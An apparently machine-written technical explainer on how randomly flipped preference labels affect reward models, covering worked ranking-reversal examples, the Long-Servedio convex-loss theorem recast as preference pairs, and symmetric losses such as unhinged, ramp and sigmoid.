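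This can reverse a ranking. In the following worked example, which is not a published result, four responses Z, M, B and A have true rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 7. Annotators make unlimited comparisons, split equally among A with Z, B with M, and M with Z, and flip 10% of the labels at random.

Three comparisons linking four responses contain no loop, so the reward model can match all three noisy probabilities exactly. Fixing the reward of Z at 0 gives:

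| Response | True reward | Learned without flips | Learned with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 3 | 3 | 1.83 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3.67 |
| A | 7 | 7 | 2.19 |

B now ranks above A by a wide margin, although A is better and every pair that the annotators compared is in the right order. A's reward comes from one comparison with a much worse response, where the ceiling removes most of A's lead. B's reward adds up two smaller gaps, each of which the ceiling reduces less. More labels on the same three pairs would not correct the order. One of the six possible pairs is in the wrong order, so the reward model's error rate is 17%, which in this small case is higher than the annotators'.

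Direct comparisons of A and B can correct it. Annotators would favour A in 68% of them even after flips, but these labels have to outweigh the effect of the other three links. A and B tie when direct comparisons are about 27% as frequent as each of those links, or roughly one in twelve of all comparisons. If all four pairs are equally frequent, A leads by about 0.5, half its true lead.

How easily this happens depends on the size of the rewards. In this example, a flip rate of 0.2% is enough to put B on top, because the careful preference for A over Z is 99.9% and even rare flips greatly increase the remaining 0.1% in relative terms. If all the true rewards were a third as large, a 10% flip rate would leave the order intact, with A at 1.58 and B at 1.55. Preference data in which most choices are close is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than data that pairs excellent responses with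 terrible ones.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that any model that relies on score differences is sensitive to small changes in near-certain preferences. In their example, response k beats response j with probability 0.02. If i beats k with probability 0.9801, the model implies that i beats j half the time. If i beats k with probability 0.9999 instead, their formula implies that i beats j with probability 0.995, though they print 0.96. Random flips change near-certain probabilities by much more than the difference between 0.9801 and 0.9999. A 10% flip rate lowers A's probability of beating Z from 0.999 to 0.899.

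The example also contradicts a guarantee published by Nishimori and colleagues. They state that the minimiser of any calibrated loss ranks all responses correctly if the majority prefers the better response in every pair and every pair has some chance of being compared. Flipping labels with probability below one half preserves the majorities, and adding a few comparisons of each missing pair would meet the second condition and still leave B above A. Their proof has a gap because it relies on a theorem about scoring functions that can assign any value to any pair. A reward model can score a pair only by the difference between two rewards, so its best fit may fall short of the optimum in that theorem.

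This happens because the logistic loss has the right link for clean labels but the wrong one for flipped labels, not because the loss is convex. The squared loss (z − 1)² is also convex, and random flips only multiply all its learned rewards by 1 − 2ρ, which cannot change their order. However, the squared loss misorders these four responses even without flips, with A at 1.00 and B at 1.81, because its link does not match the Bradley-Terry model that produced the labels.

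### Why the choice of pairs matters

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general condition behind the example. A set of preferences fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly when each response y has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′). The odds along a chain of responses, such as A to B to M to Z, must therefore multiply to the odds of the first beating the last. Without flips, the odds of A beating Z are 1,097 to 1, the product of 2.72 for A over B, 20.1 for B over M and 20.1 for M over Z. With 10% of labels flipped, that product is about 85, but the odds of A beating Z are only 8.9 to 1.

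They also work out what the logistic loss does when no reward function fits. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed preference probability and the one the reward model implies. (This divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move further apart.) Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so training finds a compromise that favours common comparisons. This explains why the ranking of A and B depended on how often they were compared.

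In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward function could fit them exactly, while keeping the best-fitting rewards the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards approached the best-fitting rewards in both versions. The average error in the pairwise probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original preferences and from 10.2 to 6.6 points with the altered ones. The experiment confirms that more data does not remove the misfit. It could not test for changes in ranking, because the alteration was designed to avoid them.

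*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best reward model depends on the distribution from which developers sample the responses. Two teams with the same annotators, the same loss and unlimited labels could therefore learn different rewards if they sample responses from different distributions.

Differences in taste have the same effect, because the formula for q also describes a population in which a share ρ of the annotators want the opposite of what everyone else wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies populations with several types of user and finds that DPO's ranking can depend on how often each response appears in the dataset, even with complete coverage and infinite data. In one example, raising the sampling probability of a third response from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's ranking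 of the other two.

Label flips are one of several possible causes when a ranking changes with the mix of pairs compared. A policy that is too simple can also cause this. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) trains a policy with a single adjustable parameter on three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With ten comparisons of each pair, the policy gives the best response a probability of 0.48, the highest of the three. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, that probability falls to 0.21, the lowest of the three.

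Real preference data rarely contains explicit chains such as A–Z–M–B, because most responses appear only once. Comparisons are instead linked through similar responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a suitable neural network then recovers the true reward differences as the data grows, assuming that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Random flips break this assumption. These papers don't measure how often the resulting misfit reverses a ranking in a language reward model, and the four-response example can't be used to estimate this.

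Until someone does, the easiest precaution is to compare good responses with each other as well as with bad ones. This matters most when the reward model is used to choose among good responses.

### What changes with finite data

Memorising labels is a different problem from shrinkage and misfit, which come from the label probabilities and persist with unlimited data. Shrinkage lowers margins, whereas memorisation pushes them up, past the limit of 2.20 at which the logistic loss should settle when 10% of labels are flipped. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work by Azar and colleagues on this kind of overfitting in DPO.

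Training accuracy can show that a reward model has memorised annotators' mistakes. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a model that has learned only the true preferences can agree with at most about 90% of the recorded labels. A model that agrees with 99% of them must have memorised some mistakes. This check does not work for systematic errors, because a model can learn to predict those from the responses.

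Stopping training early limits memorisation. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and SLiC when training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. The paper assumes that prompts fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation, with one answer correct for the first cluster and the other for the second, and that labels flip at random with probability ρ.

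If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero until the flip rate ρ is near ½. The guarantee holds for flip rates up to ½ minus a term that shrinks like √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons. For less separated clusters, the data needed to withstand a given flip rate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Close to ρ = ½, the error rises almost linearly towards 50%.

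The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² has a simple origin. Flips shrink the distance between q and one half by 1 − 2ρ, while the sampling error of an estimated probability falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Near an even split, the following multiples of the clean data are needed to detect which response is better:

| Flip rate | Data needed relative to no flips |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
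| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Moderate random noise is therefore a cost that a developer can pay with more data, and noise close to one half is not.

Im and Li tested the theory by fine-tuning Llama models for two epochs on sets of statements about AI behaviour, flipping up to half of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples the model separated well than for one where it did not. Among the models, an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters separated the examples best and tolerated the most noise, while a base model with 3 billion was worst at both.

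These results do not settle the question for reward models in general. Every prompt in the theory has the same two possible answers, so there is only one reward difference, which does not have to be consistent with any others, and the misordering of A and B cannot arise. The theory also does not cover networks trained until they fit nearly every label, where memorisation should be worst. Im and Li suggest that their bound would also hold for flip rates that vary between examples, with the average rate in place of ρ. That seems plausible when the variation is unrelated to the content, but if the flips concentrate on one kind of pair, the average can be low while most labels of that kind are wrong.

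Pukdee and colleagues allow for many responses. Their bound on ranking accuracy depends on the size of the true reward differences and on the *connectivity* of the data, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the rewards of the responses that the model will face later. An estimation error doesn't change the ranking of two responses as long as it is smaller than the difference between their rewards. Flips shrink the differences, so smaller errors can change the ranking, though the bound itself assumes clean Bradley-Terry preferences.

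They measured both quantities on four public datasets, training a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and testing all four on UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model supplying the correct answers:

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
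| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The result for SHP provides a check on the noise estimates in the previous section, where an automatic tool estimated that 47.8% of its labels were wrong. If labels were flipped at random at that rate, a developer would need about 500 times as much data as with clean labels, so 10,000 pairs would be about as informative as 20 clean ones. A reward model could hardly reach 78% accuracy with so little data. PKU-SafeRLHF, with an estimated 1.4% of labels wrong, produced a less accurate model, probably because its safety comparisons have little to do with general instructions.

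## How random flips can defeat every standard convex loss in a linear model

As the example of A and B showed, random flips can make a reward model misorder responses even when it is free to give each response any reward. The failure can be much worse when the model is too simple to fit the labels, and most of the distrust of convex losses comes from this case. That distrust goes back to research on boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules and adjusts one weight at a time. Many boosting algorithms minimise a convex loss, and Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that even rare random flips can leave a classifier trained this way no more accurate than random guessing.

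### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem applies to losses that Long and Servedio call *convex potentials*. A loss is a convex potential if, as a function of the margin,

- it is convex, never increases and has a continuous slope;
- its slope at zero is negative;
- it approaches zero as the margin grows.

The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions. The theorem does not cover the hinge, squared or unhinged losses, because the hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1, the squared loss rises again above 1, and the unhinged loss falls below zero.

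Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate the result compactly. For every convex potential and every flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a set of examples with two features such that

- some linear model classifies every clean example correctly, with a margin of at least some γ > 0;
- every linear model that minimises the loss on the flipped labels gets half of the clean examples wrong.

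The dataset in the theorem is chosen after the loss and the flip rate, and it depends on both. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* summarises the theorem as if a single dataset defeated every convex potential at every flip rate, which is a much stronger claim. The theorem does not settle whether the logistic loss fails on a particular developer's dataset.

The dataset in the proof has four examples, all labelled positive. Long and Servedio call (1, 0) the large-margin example, (γ, 5γ) the puller, and the two copies of (γ, −γ) the penalisers. A model that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly.

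### The four examples as preference pairs

Long and Servedio wrote about classification and did not discuss preferences. The following translation is a worked illustration, not a published result.

Suppose a reward model scores each response as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × detail. Each of the four examples then represents a pair of responses, and its two features are the differences in accuracy and detail, preferred minus rejected. The margin of a pair is w₁ times the difference in accuracy plus w₂ times the difference in detail. Flipping a label swaps the two responses, which reverses the sign of both differences.

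Careful annotators in this illustration care only about accuracy, and γ is 0.05:

| Pair | Copies | Difference in accuracy | Difference in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Penaliser | 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

In the large-margin pair, the preferred response is far more accurate. In the other three pairs, it is only slightly more accurate. It is also much more detailed in one of these (the puller) and slightly less detailed in the other two (the penalisers).

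A footnote in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* notes that the example works only if the model has no constant term, because a classifier with one could label everything positive. The example suits reward models well because constant terms cancel in reward differences.

### The logistic loss at a 10% flip rate

With 10% of labels flipped, the logistic loss pulls the margin of every pair towards 2.20, the ceiling from the previous section. The large-margin pair reaches this when the weight on accuracy is 2.20. If the weight on detail is zero, the other pairs reach it only when the weight on accuracy is 44. At that weight, every flipped label on the large-margin pair would add 44 to the total loss, compared with 2.3 at a weight of 2.20. The correct direction therefore leads to a high loss, and training finds a compromise with a lower one.

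To find the compromise, let g(z) = 0.9 − σ(z). This is the average force with which the labels push a pair's margin z upwards, and it is negative once the margin exceeds 2.20. At the minimum, the forces on each weight cancel:

accuracy: g(z_large) + 2γ g(z_penaliser) + γ g(z_puller) = 0

detail: −2γ g(z_penaliser) + 5γ g(z_puller) = 0

The solution is a weight of 2.92 on accuracy and 3.54 on detail.

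| Pair | Learned margin | Predicted probability of the correct label | Force g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 2.92 | 0.949 | −0.049 |
| Puller | 1.03 | 0.737 | 0.163 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | −0.031 | 0.492 | 0.408 |

The flipped labels on the large-margin pair keep the weight on accuracy small, so training can further lower the loss on the remaining pairs only by changing the weight on detail. The puller pushes that weight up and the two penalisers push it down. Because the puller's difference in detail is five times a penaliser's, its effect is stronger until its own margin has grown. By then the weight on detail exceeds the weight on accuracy, and the model scores the less accurate response higher in both penaliser pairs.

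Long and Servedio (2008) describe this as a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. A convex loss penalises confident errors heavily, so minimising it leads to many small-loss errors instead.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the model misorders 50% of the pairs, but only by a small margin. If both weights were about 3.07, the penalisers would be tied, and the average loss would rise only from 0.5410 to 0.5415. As γ shrinks towards zero, the penalisers' margin approaches −0.19. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.45, although nine in ten labels on these pairs are correct.

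### How extreme the data has to be

The same two equations give the largest γ at which minimising the logistic loss misorders the penalisers. The last column shows the corresponding ratio between the large difference in accuracy and the small ones.

| Flip rate | Fails when γ is below | Large difference relative to small ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0085 | more than 118 times |
| 5% | 0.040 | more than 25 times |
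| 10% | 0.057 | more than 17 times |
| 20% | 0.072 | more than 14 times |
| 30% | 0.079 | more than 13 times |

The failure can occur at any flip rate above zero, but lower rates require more lopsided data. With γ fixed at 0.05, a linear model trained with the logistic loss ranks all four pairs correctly until the flip rate passes about 7.4%.

The theorem assumes that the correct labels are certain, but the same failure can occur when preferences are uncertain, as real ones usually are. Suppose careful annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a true weight of 100 on accuracy and 0 on detail, and let γ be 0.01. They then prefer the more accurate response in the puller and penaliser pairs only 73% of the time. Without flips, the logistic loss recovers the true weights. With 10% of labels flipped, it learns weights of 2.25 on accuracy and 8.08 on detail, and it misorders the penalisers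 again. The cause is the same ceiling on the large-margin pair's best margin. In a linear model, that ceiling also limits what the model can learn about accuracy from every other pair.

The failure can also occur when all the features have the same scale. Long and Servedio (2009), a longer version of the paper, includes an experiment with 21 features, each either −1 or 1. A majority vote over all 21 classifies every clean example correctly. In a quarter of the examples, all the features agree with the label. In another quarter, only the first 11 do, and in the remaining half, 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10 do. A model that puts too much weight on the first 11 features therefore misclassifies that half.

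Long and Servedio flipped 10% of the labels in 100 such datasets of 4,000 examples. After 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% with the exponential loss, 30% with the logistic loss and 27% with a loss that is linear for negative margins. Even if these figures count flipped labels as errors, the majority vote would have had an error of 10%. The loss that penalises confident errors least did best, which fits the explanation, but the differences between the losses are small compared with their distance from 10%.

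### Whether stopping early or limiting the weights helps

The longer paper also rules out two common precautions for boosting. One is to stop training early. Long and Servedio rotate the four examples so that the bad solution lies along a single feature, and the algorithm reaches it in its first step.

This argument depends on adjusting one weight at a time. Reward models train by gradient descent, which changes all the weights together and is unaffected by rotating the features. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient step on the four pairs is in the direction (1.15, 0.15), which ranks them all correctly. The ranking becomes wrong only later, as the weight on detail grows relative to the other weight. Early stopping can therefore help a linear reward model in a case where it does not help boosting.

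The other precaution is L1 regularisation, which limits the sum of the absolute weights. For this, Long and Servedio use a different dataset, in which (2γ, −γ) is slightly more common than (−γ, 2γ). If γ is small enough for the given limit, the best model puts all its weight on the first feature and misclassifies (−γ, 2γ), which makes up nearly half the data. The same calculation gives the same result without any flips, so the example shows that a tight L1 limit can ruin a model but is little evidence about label noise.

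L2 regularisation, by contrast, penalises the sum of the squared weights. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proves that as this penalty grows, the solution for any twice-differentiable convex potential approaches the direction of the unhinged solution. A strong penalty keeps all the margins close to zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line, the shape of the unhinged loss. The hinge loss gives the same solution as the unhinged loss once the penalty is large enough. Random flips shorten the unhinged weight vector by the factor 1 − 2ρ but do not change its direction, so they cannot change the order of any pair.

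On the four preference pairs, the unhinged loss again gives the direction (1.15, 0.15). Even a weak penalty helps. Adding (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the average logistic loss puts the penalisers back in the right order for any λ above about 0.001. At λ = 0.01, the weights are about 2.0 and 1.0.

The penalty that gives this protection also shrinks the reward differences, so they no longer match the label probabilities. A heavily regularised model also has the same faults as one trained with the unhinged loss, which can misclassify half the examples even without flips. For a linear reward model, it makes more sense to compare a range of penalties on carefully labelled held-out pairs than to choose the strongest.

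### The case against the linear model

Mansour and colleagues start from an apparent contradiction. Predicting the true label probability minimises a proper loss, and after flips that probability is 1 − ρ for each of the four examples. A model that predicted this would make no mistakes, yet minimising a proper loss gives a model no more accurate than a coin flip.

They first check whether the shape of the loss is responsible. The original theorem covers losses that apply the same function of the margin to both labels, and they extend it to proper losses that penalise errors on the two labels differently. The linear model still gets at least half the clean examples wrong, and it can do worse than a coin flip if there is enough noise and the loss is asymmetric enough. This extension has little direct use in reward modelling, where the loss applies the same function whichever response won, but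 it shows that switching to one of these asymmetric losses would not avoid the failure.

They then keep the same proper losses but change the model, using a boosting algorithm that can train linear models, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, among others. In experiments on the four examples with the log loss, the squared error and two other proper losses, linear models fell to 50% accuracy once γ was below a threshold, which tended to rise with the flip rate, as in the table above. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered the correct probability at every noise level tested.

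The result for trees is modest. All four labels are positive, so a tree that has not yet split the data already predicts the right probability for every example. Adding a constant term to the linear model works in the same way, but a reward model cannot use this solution. Mansour and colleagues also prove more generally that, for losses that treat the two labels alike, flips below 50% never change the sign of a leaf's prediction in a given tree. This is because each leaf has its own prediction, and the flips leave the more probable label in each leaf unchanged.

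The nearest-neighbour result is closer to reward modelling, because that classifier can fit each example separately. A flexible reward model can do the same for the four pairs if they contain eight different responses. It gives every pair a margin of 2.20 and orders them all correctly. (When pairs share responses, the misordering of A and B can still occur.)

*Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), the version published the following year, attributes the failure to the linear model rather than to the loss or the algorithm. That is too strong as a general claim, because the failure requires both a convex loss and a linear model. Long and Servedio had already made much the same observation. A model that can represent any function can give all its predictions equally low confidence, which keeps the loss from each error small. The two sides agree on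 the mathematics and differ mainly over whether to replace the loss or the model.

Mansour and colleagues accept that some people have good reasons to keep a linear model, such as simplicity or interpretability. They write that these people might need to change the loss, even if that means giving up properness and convexity.

A loss outside the theorem can still fail. Flips only rescale the weights that the squared loss learns, but on the four preference pairs those weights are 1.13 on accuracy and 2.10 on detail even with no flipped labels, so the model misorders the penalisers from the start. Non-convex losses can also fail. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* trained linear models on samples of Long and Servedio's examples with the t-logistic loss, which is not convex. The models made no errors at a flip rate of 20% but misclassified 22% of the test examples at 30%.

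### Which reward models resemble the theorem's setting

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model is a language model with a small linear head, which turns the final hidden state into a single number. If the developer freezes the language model and trains only the head, training fits a linear model on fixed features. The theorem does not apply when training also changes the language model, because the features can then adapt to the labels.

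Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built a reward model of the second kind, a linear head with no constant term on a frozen model that processes images and text. They trained the head, which has 2,048 weights in the smallest version, with a logistic loss on reward differences. They prove that with a fixed quadratic penalty, the best weights come from an average of the feature differences that weights each pair by the probability the head gives to the opposite of its label. If annotators had flipped some labels, a large-margin pair with a flipped label would get a weight close to one in this average, which is how the four-pair example fails.

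Even so, a linear head with thousands of features is much harder to defeat than one with two. The theorem depends on having too few features to set the margins independently. In the example, one more feature would let the linear model give every pair a margin of 2.20, if that feature made the three distinct feature differences linearly independent. A frozen language model supplies thousands of features, but a preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, so thousands of features may still be too few.

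Li and colleagues showed that one type of head can be adequate for some data and too simple for other data. They trained it mostly to tell real image captions from copies with a deliberate change, such as a red fence turned blue. In all 540 training configurations, the head ordered at least 99.5% of such pairs correctly. On 15,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset, training the whole model instead of only the head raised benchmark accuracy by 11 points, to 61.3%. The head alone clearly failed to capture something in those pairs, although the comparison does not show whether wrong labels contributed. In the caption experiments, where few labels were likely to be wrong, changing the form of the loss changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points.

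Other designs come close to the theorem's setting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the language model and updates only the reward head while the policy is learning, mainly to save computation. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applies a linear layer to the hidden states from every layer of a language model. The linear layer outputs a reward and an averaging weight for each token, so the final score is not strictly linear in the parameters.

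Reward models that adapt to individual users may be the closest match to the theorem's setting. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), all users share a set of learned features, and each user has a short vector of weights on them. The LoRe method, which *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, gives each user weights on a few shared reward directions and fits them with the logistic loss. Once the shared part is fixed, fitting a new user's weights is a linear logistic regression with few features and no constant term, often on few labels. If that user sometimes clicks the wrong response, a few pairs with very large feature differences could distort the weights in the way the theorem describes.

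*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits such weights for image generation and adds a Gaussian prior, equivalent to an L2 penalty. One version penalizes the difference between the user's weights and those shared by everyone. A strong penalty then pulls the user's weights towards the population average instead of towards zero, so the result about the unhinged loss does not carry over directly. A strong penalty should still stop a few flipped labels from dominating, but the fitted weights would also lose some of what is distinctive about the user.

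Fully trained reward models usually have the opposite problem, which is memorisation. A network that can memorise individual pairs can fit a large flipped pair without getting two small ones wrong. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that training loss dropped sharply at each pass through the data, a sign that the models had memorised the examples, while validation accuracy was best after one pass. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, says that the reward model's performance collapsed catastrophically on a second pass. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls a single pass common practice, although several recent projects have had good results with two or more.

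*RewardBench 2* also trained reward models on data with flipped preferences and found that they performed poorly. This confirms that flips can harm large models, but it does not show whether the logistic loss made the harm worse. A direct test would flip a known share of the labels and compare several losses, once with a frozen language model and once with full training.

Without such a test, low training accuracy can roughly indicate that a reward model is too simple. In the four-pair example, the model agrees with only 50% of the recorded labels, whereas the correct order would agree with 90%. In real preference data, annotators also differ in taste, which lowers the achievable accuracy by an unknown amount. A better check is therefore to train a more flexible model on the same labels and compare the two on held-out pairs. If the flexible model does clearly better, the developer should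 add features or unfreeze some layers before looking for a different loss.

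## Symmetric losses: unhinged, ramp and sigmoid

A developer cannot always make a reward model more flexible. A model that learns one user's taste from a few clicks, for example, has to stay small. The remaining option is to change the loss. Symmetric losses are the obvious candidates because they protect against randomly flipped labels with every model, including the linear ones on which the logistic loss can fail.

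### Why random flips do not change the best model

For a symmetric loss φ, φ(z) + φ(−z) is a constant K. Let z be the margin of a pair under its correct label, and suppose annotators flip that label with probability ρ. The expected loss on the pair is

(1 − ρ)φ(z) + ρφ(−z)

= (1 − ρ)φ(z) + ρ(K − φ(z))

= (1 − 2ρ)φ(z) + ρK.

Flips therefore multiply the clean loss by 1 − 2ρ and add a constant. If ρ is below one half and the same for every pair, the reward model with the lowest expected loss on clean labels also has the lowest expected loss on flipped ones, so the developer does not need to know ρ.

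Accounts differ on who found this first. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, by Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues, credits Manwani and Sastry (2013), while *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* credits a 2015 paper by Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry. Van Rooyen and colleagues added a converse, that only a symmetric loss ranks all possible models by expected loss in the same order on clean and flipped labels, whatever the flip rate.

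The condition also explains how flips affect other losses. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show that every loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that is the same for either label. For the logistic loss, the symmetric part is −z/2. The label-independent part is ½log(1 + e^(−z)) + ½log(1 + e^z), which is lowest at zero and so pulls every reward difference towards zero. On average, flips multiply the symmetric part by 1 − 2ρ and leave the other part unchanged, which causes the shrinkage described earlier.

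All of this concerns the expected loss, which a developer could know exactly only with unlimited data. For the unhinged loss with bounded scores, van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a model's excess loss on clean labels equals its excess loss on labels flipped at rate ρ, divided by 1 − 2ρ. At a 40% flip rate, the excess loss on clean labels is therefore five times the excess loss on flipped labels.

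### The unhinged loss and its counterexample

A short proof shows why the unhinged loss, 1 − z, is the only convex symmetric loss, up to scale and shift. If φ is convex and symmetric, then φ(z) = K − φ(−z) is also concave, and only a straight line is both. (The squared loss also keeps its order under flips in a linear model, but flips change how it compares models that are not optimal.)

Van Rooyen and colleagues tested the unhinged loss on samples drawn from the examples in Long and Servedio's 2008 theorem. Linear models trained with it made no errors at flip rates up to 40%. With the hinge loss, the average error was 15% at a 10% flip rate and 42% at a 40% flip rate.

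However, a loss can give the same result with and without flips because both results are bad. Long and Servedio demonstrated this in 2021 with another small dataset that a linear model can classify perfectly. In terms of preference pairs, with their parameter γ set to 0.08, it looks like this:

| Share of pairs | Difference in accuracy | Difference in detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.997 |
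| 1/2 | 0.08 | −0.16 |

Scoring responses by accuracy alone orders every pair correctly. In a linear model with a limit on the length of the weight vector, the unhinged loss instead gives weights proportional to the average difference, here 0.31 on accuracy and 0.17 on detail. The last pair then has a slightly negative margin, so the model misorders half the data even with no flipped labels. Flips shorten the average difference but don't change its direction, so the error stays at 50%.

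The logistic loss orders all of these pairs correctly on clean labels. It still does so when annotators flip 10% of the labels, where the same calculation as in the previous section gives weights of 3.44 and 1.00. On this dataset, the logistic loss does better on noisy labels than the loss with a guarantee does on clean labels, even though the logistic loss is convex and has no guarantee.

This happens because the unhinged loss has a constant slope, so increasing an already large margin lowers the loss as much as an equal increase that corrects a misordered pair.

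If a reward model can give each response any reward, the constant slope means that each win by a response lowers the loss by that response's reward, and each defeat raises the loss by the same amount. With a penalty on squared rewards added, the reward that minimizes the total is proportional to the response's wins minus its defeats, regardless of its opponents.

This worked example is not a published result. Four responses have true rewards of 0, 1, 5 and 6, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model without errors. They compare the responses worth 0 and 1 as often as those worth 5 and 6, and those worth 1 and 5 a quarter as often. The unhinged loss then ranks the response worth 1 above the one worth 5, because the former usually beats a worse response and the latter usually loses to a better one. Yet annotators prefer the response worth 5 in 98% of direct comparisons between the two.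 The logistic loss recovers all four rewards.

Results on real data are mixed. On one of the four datasets that van Rooyen and colleagues highlight, the unhinged loss had a 19% error rate whether 0%, 10% or 20% of labels were flipped, while the hinge loss's error rate rose from 5% to 21%. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* found that the unhinged loss did well in networks with one hidden layer but often poorly in convolutional networks, possibly because it has no lower bound. Its proposed alternative, the *barrier hinge* loss, follows the unhinged loss within a chosen range of margins and rises steeply outside it. The barrier hinge loss is convex and did better in the convolutional networks, but it is symmetric only within that range.

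### What bounded losses gain and what they cost

The ramp and sigmoid losses stay between 0 and 1, so they cannot be convex. The difference from the logistic loss is clearest in how hard one label pulls on the reward difference, which is the absolute value of the slope:

| Margin of the recorded label | Logistic | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
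| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1 | 0 | 0.007 |

When a label strongly contradicts the model, the sigmoid loss has almost no gradient and the ramp loss has none. This removes the mechanism behind the 2008 theorem, in which flipped labels on one large-margin pair held down the weight on accuracy. In that example, at any flip rate below one half, both losses favour models that order all four pairs correctly.

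Bounded losses can also help when the same response appears in several comparisons. In the earlier example with responses Z, M, B and A, with 10% of the labels flipped, minimizing the logistic loss ranked B above A unless annotators compared the two often enough. With the sigmoid loss and unlimited data, any share of direct comparisons, however small, is enough to rank A above B. Spreading the rewards far apart in the correct order brings every pair close to its lowest possible loss at once.

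On clean labels, the sigmoid loss does worse than the logistic loss at ordering responses that annotators haven't compared directly. With the logistic loss, a model can learn that A is better than B from how strongly annotators prefer each to other responses. The sigmoid loss uses only which response the majority prefers, and the comparisons of A with Z, B with M and M with Z don't settle the order of A and B. Annotators never compare most responses directly, so a reward model that loses the size of the preferences can also lose part of the order. How much it loses in practice depends on how the network generalizes from similar responses.

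Optimisation is also harder. The small gradient at large negative margins protects the model from wrong labels, but it keeps correct labels from fixing confident mistakes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a network on clean labels from CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories. It reached only 16.7% accuracy with the bounded *mean absolute error*, compared with 77.3% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 74.7% with a multi-class version of the unhinged loss.

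With two classes, the mean absolute error is the sigmoid loss, but a reward model is unlikely to fail this badly. With 100 categories, an untrained network gives the correct one a probability of about 1%, where the slope of the loss is about 0.01. An untrained reward model starts near a margin of zero, where the sigmoid loss is steepest. The risk is greater when a developer continues training an existing reward model, because that model may already score the worse response much higher in some pairs.

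### SymPO in theory

Nishimori and colleagues used these losses in a training method called Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). It trains the policy directly with DPO's margin but replaces the logistic loss with the ramp or sigmoid loss.

They argue that a learned reward can give up magnitudes if it has *rank preservation*, meaning that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. They prove that the optimal policy for a rank-preserving reward has a higher average true reward than the base model, if the base model can produce every response and not all responses are equally good. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its learned reward. When the learned reward preserves rank, every response that gains probability is at least as good as every response that loses some, so the average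 true reward rises.

This guarantee is modest because it sets no minimum improvement and no longer holds if even one pair is misordered. A trained reward model misorders many pairs, so the theorem mostly explains why some improvement is possible without relying on magnitudes.

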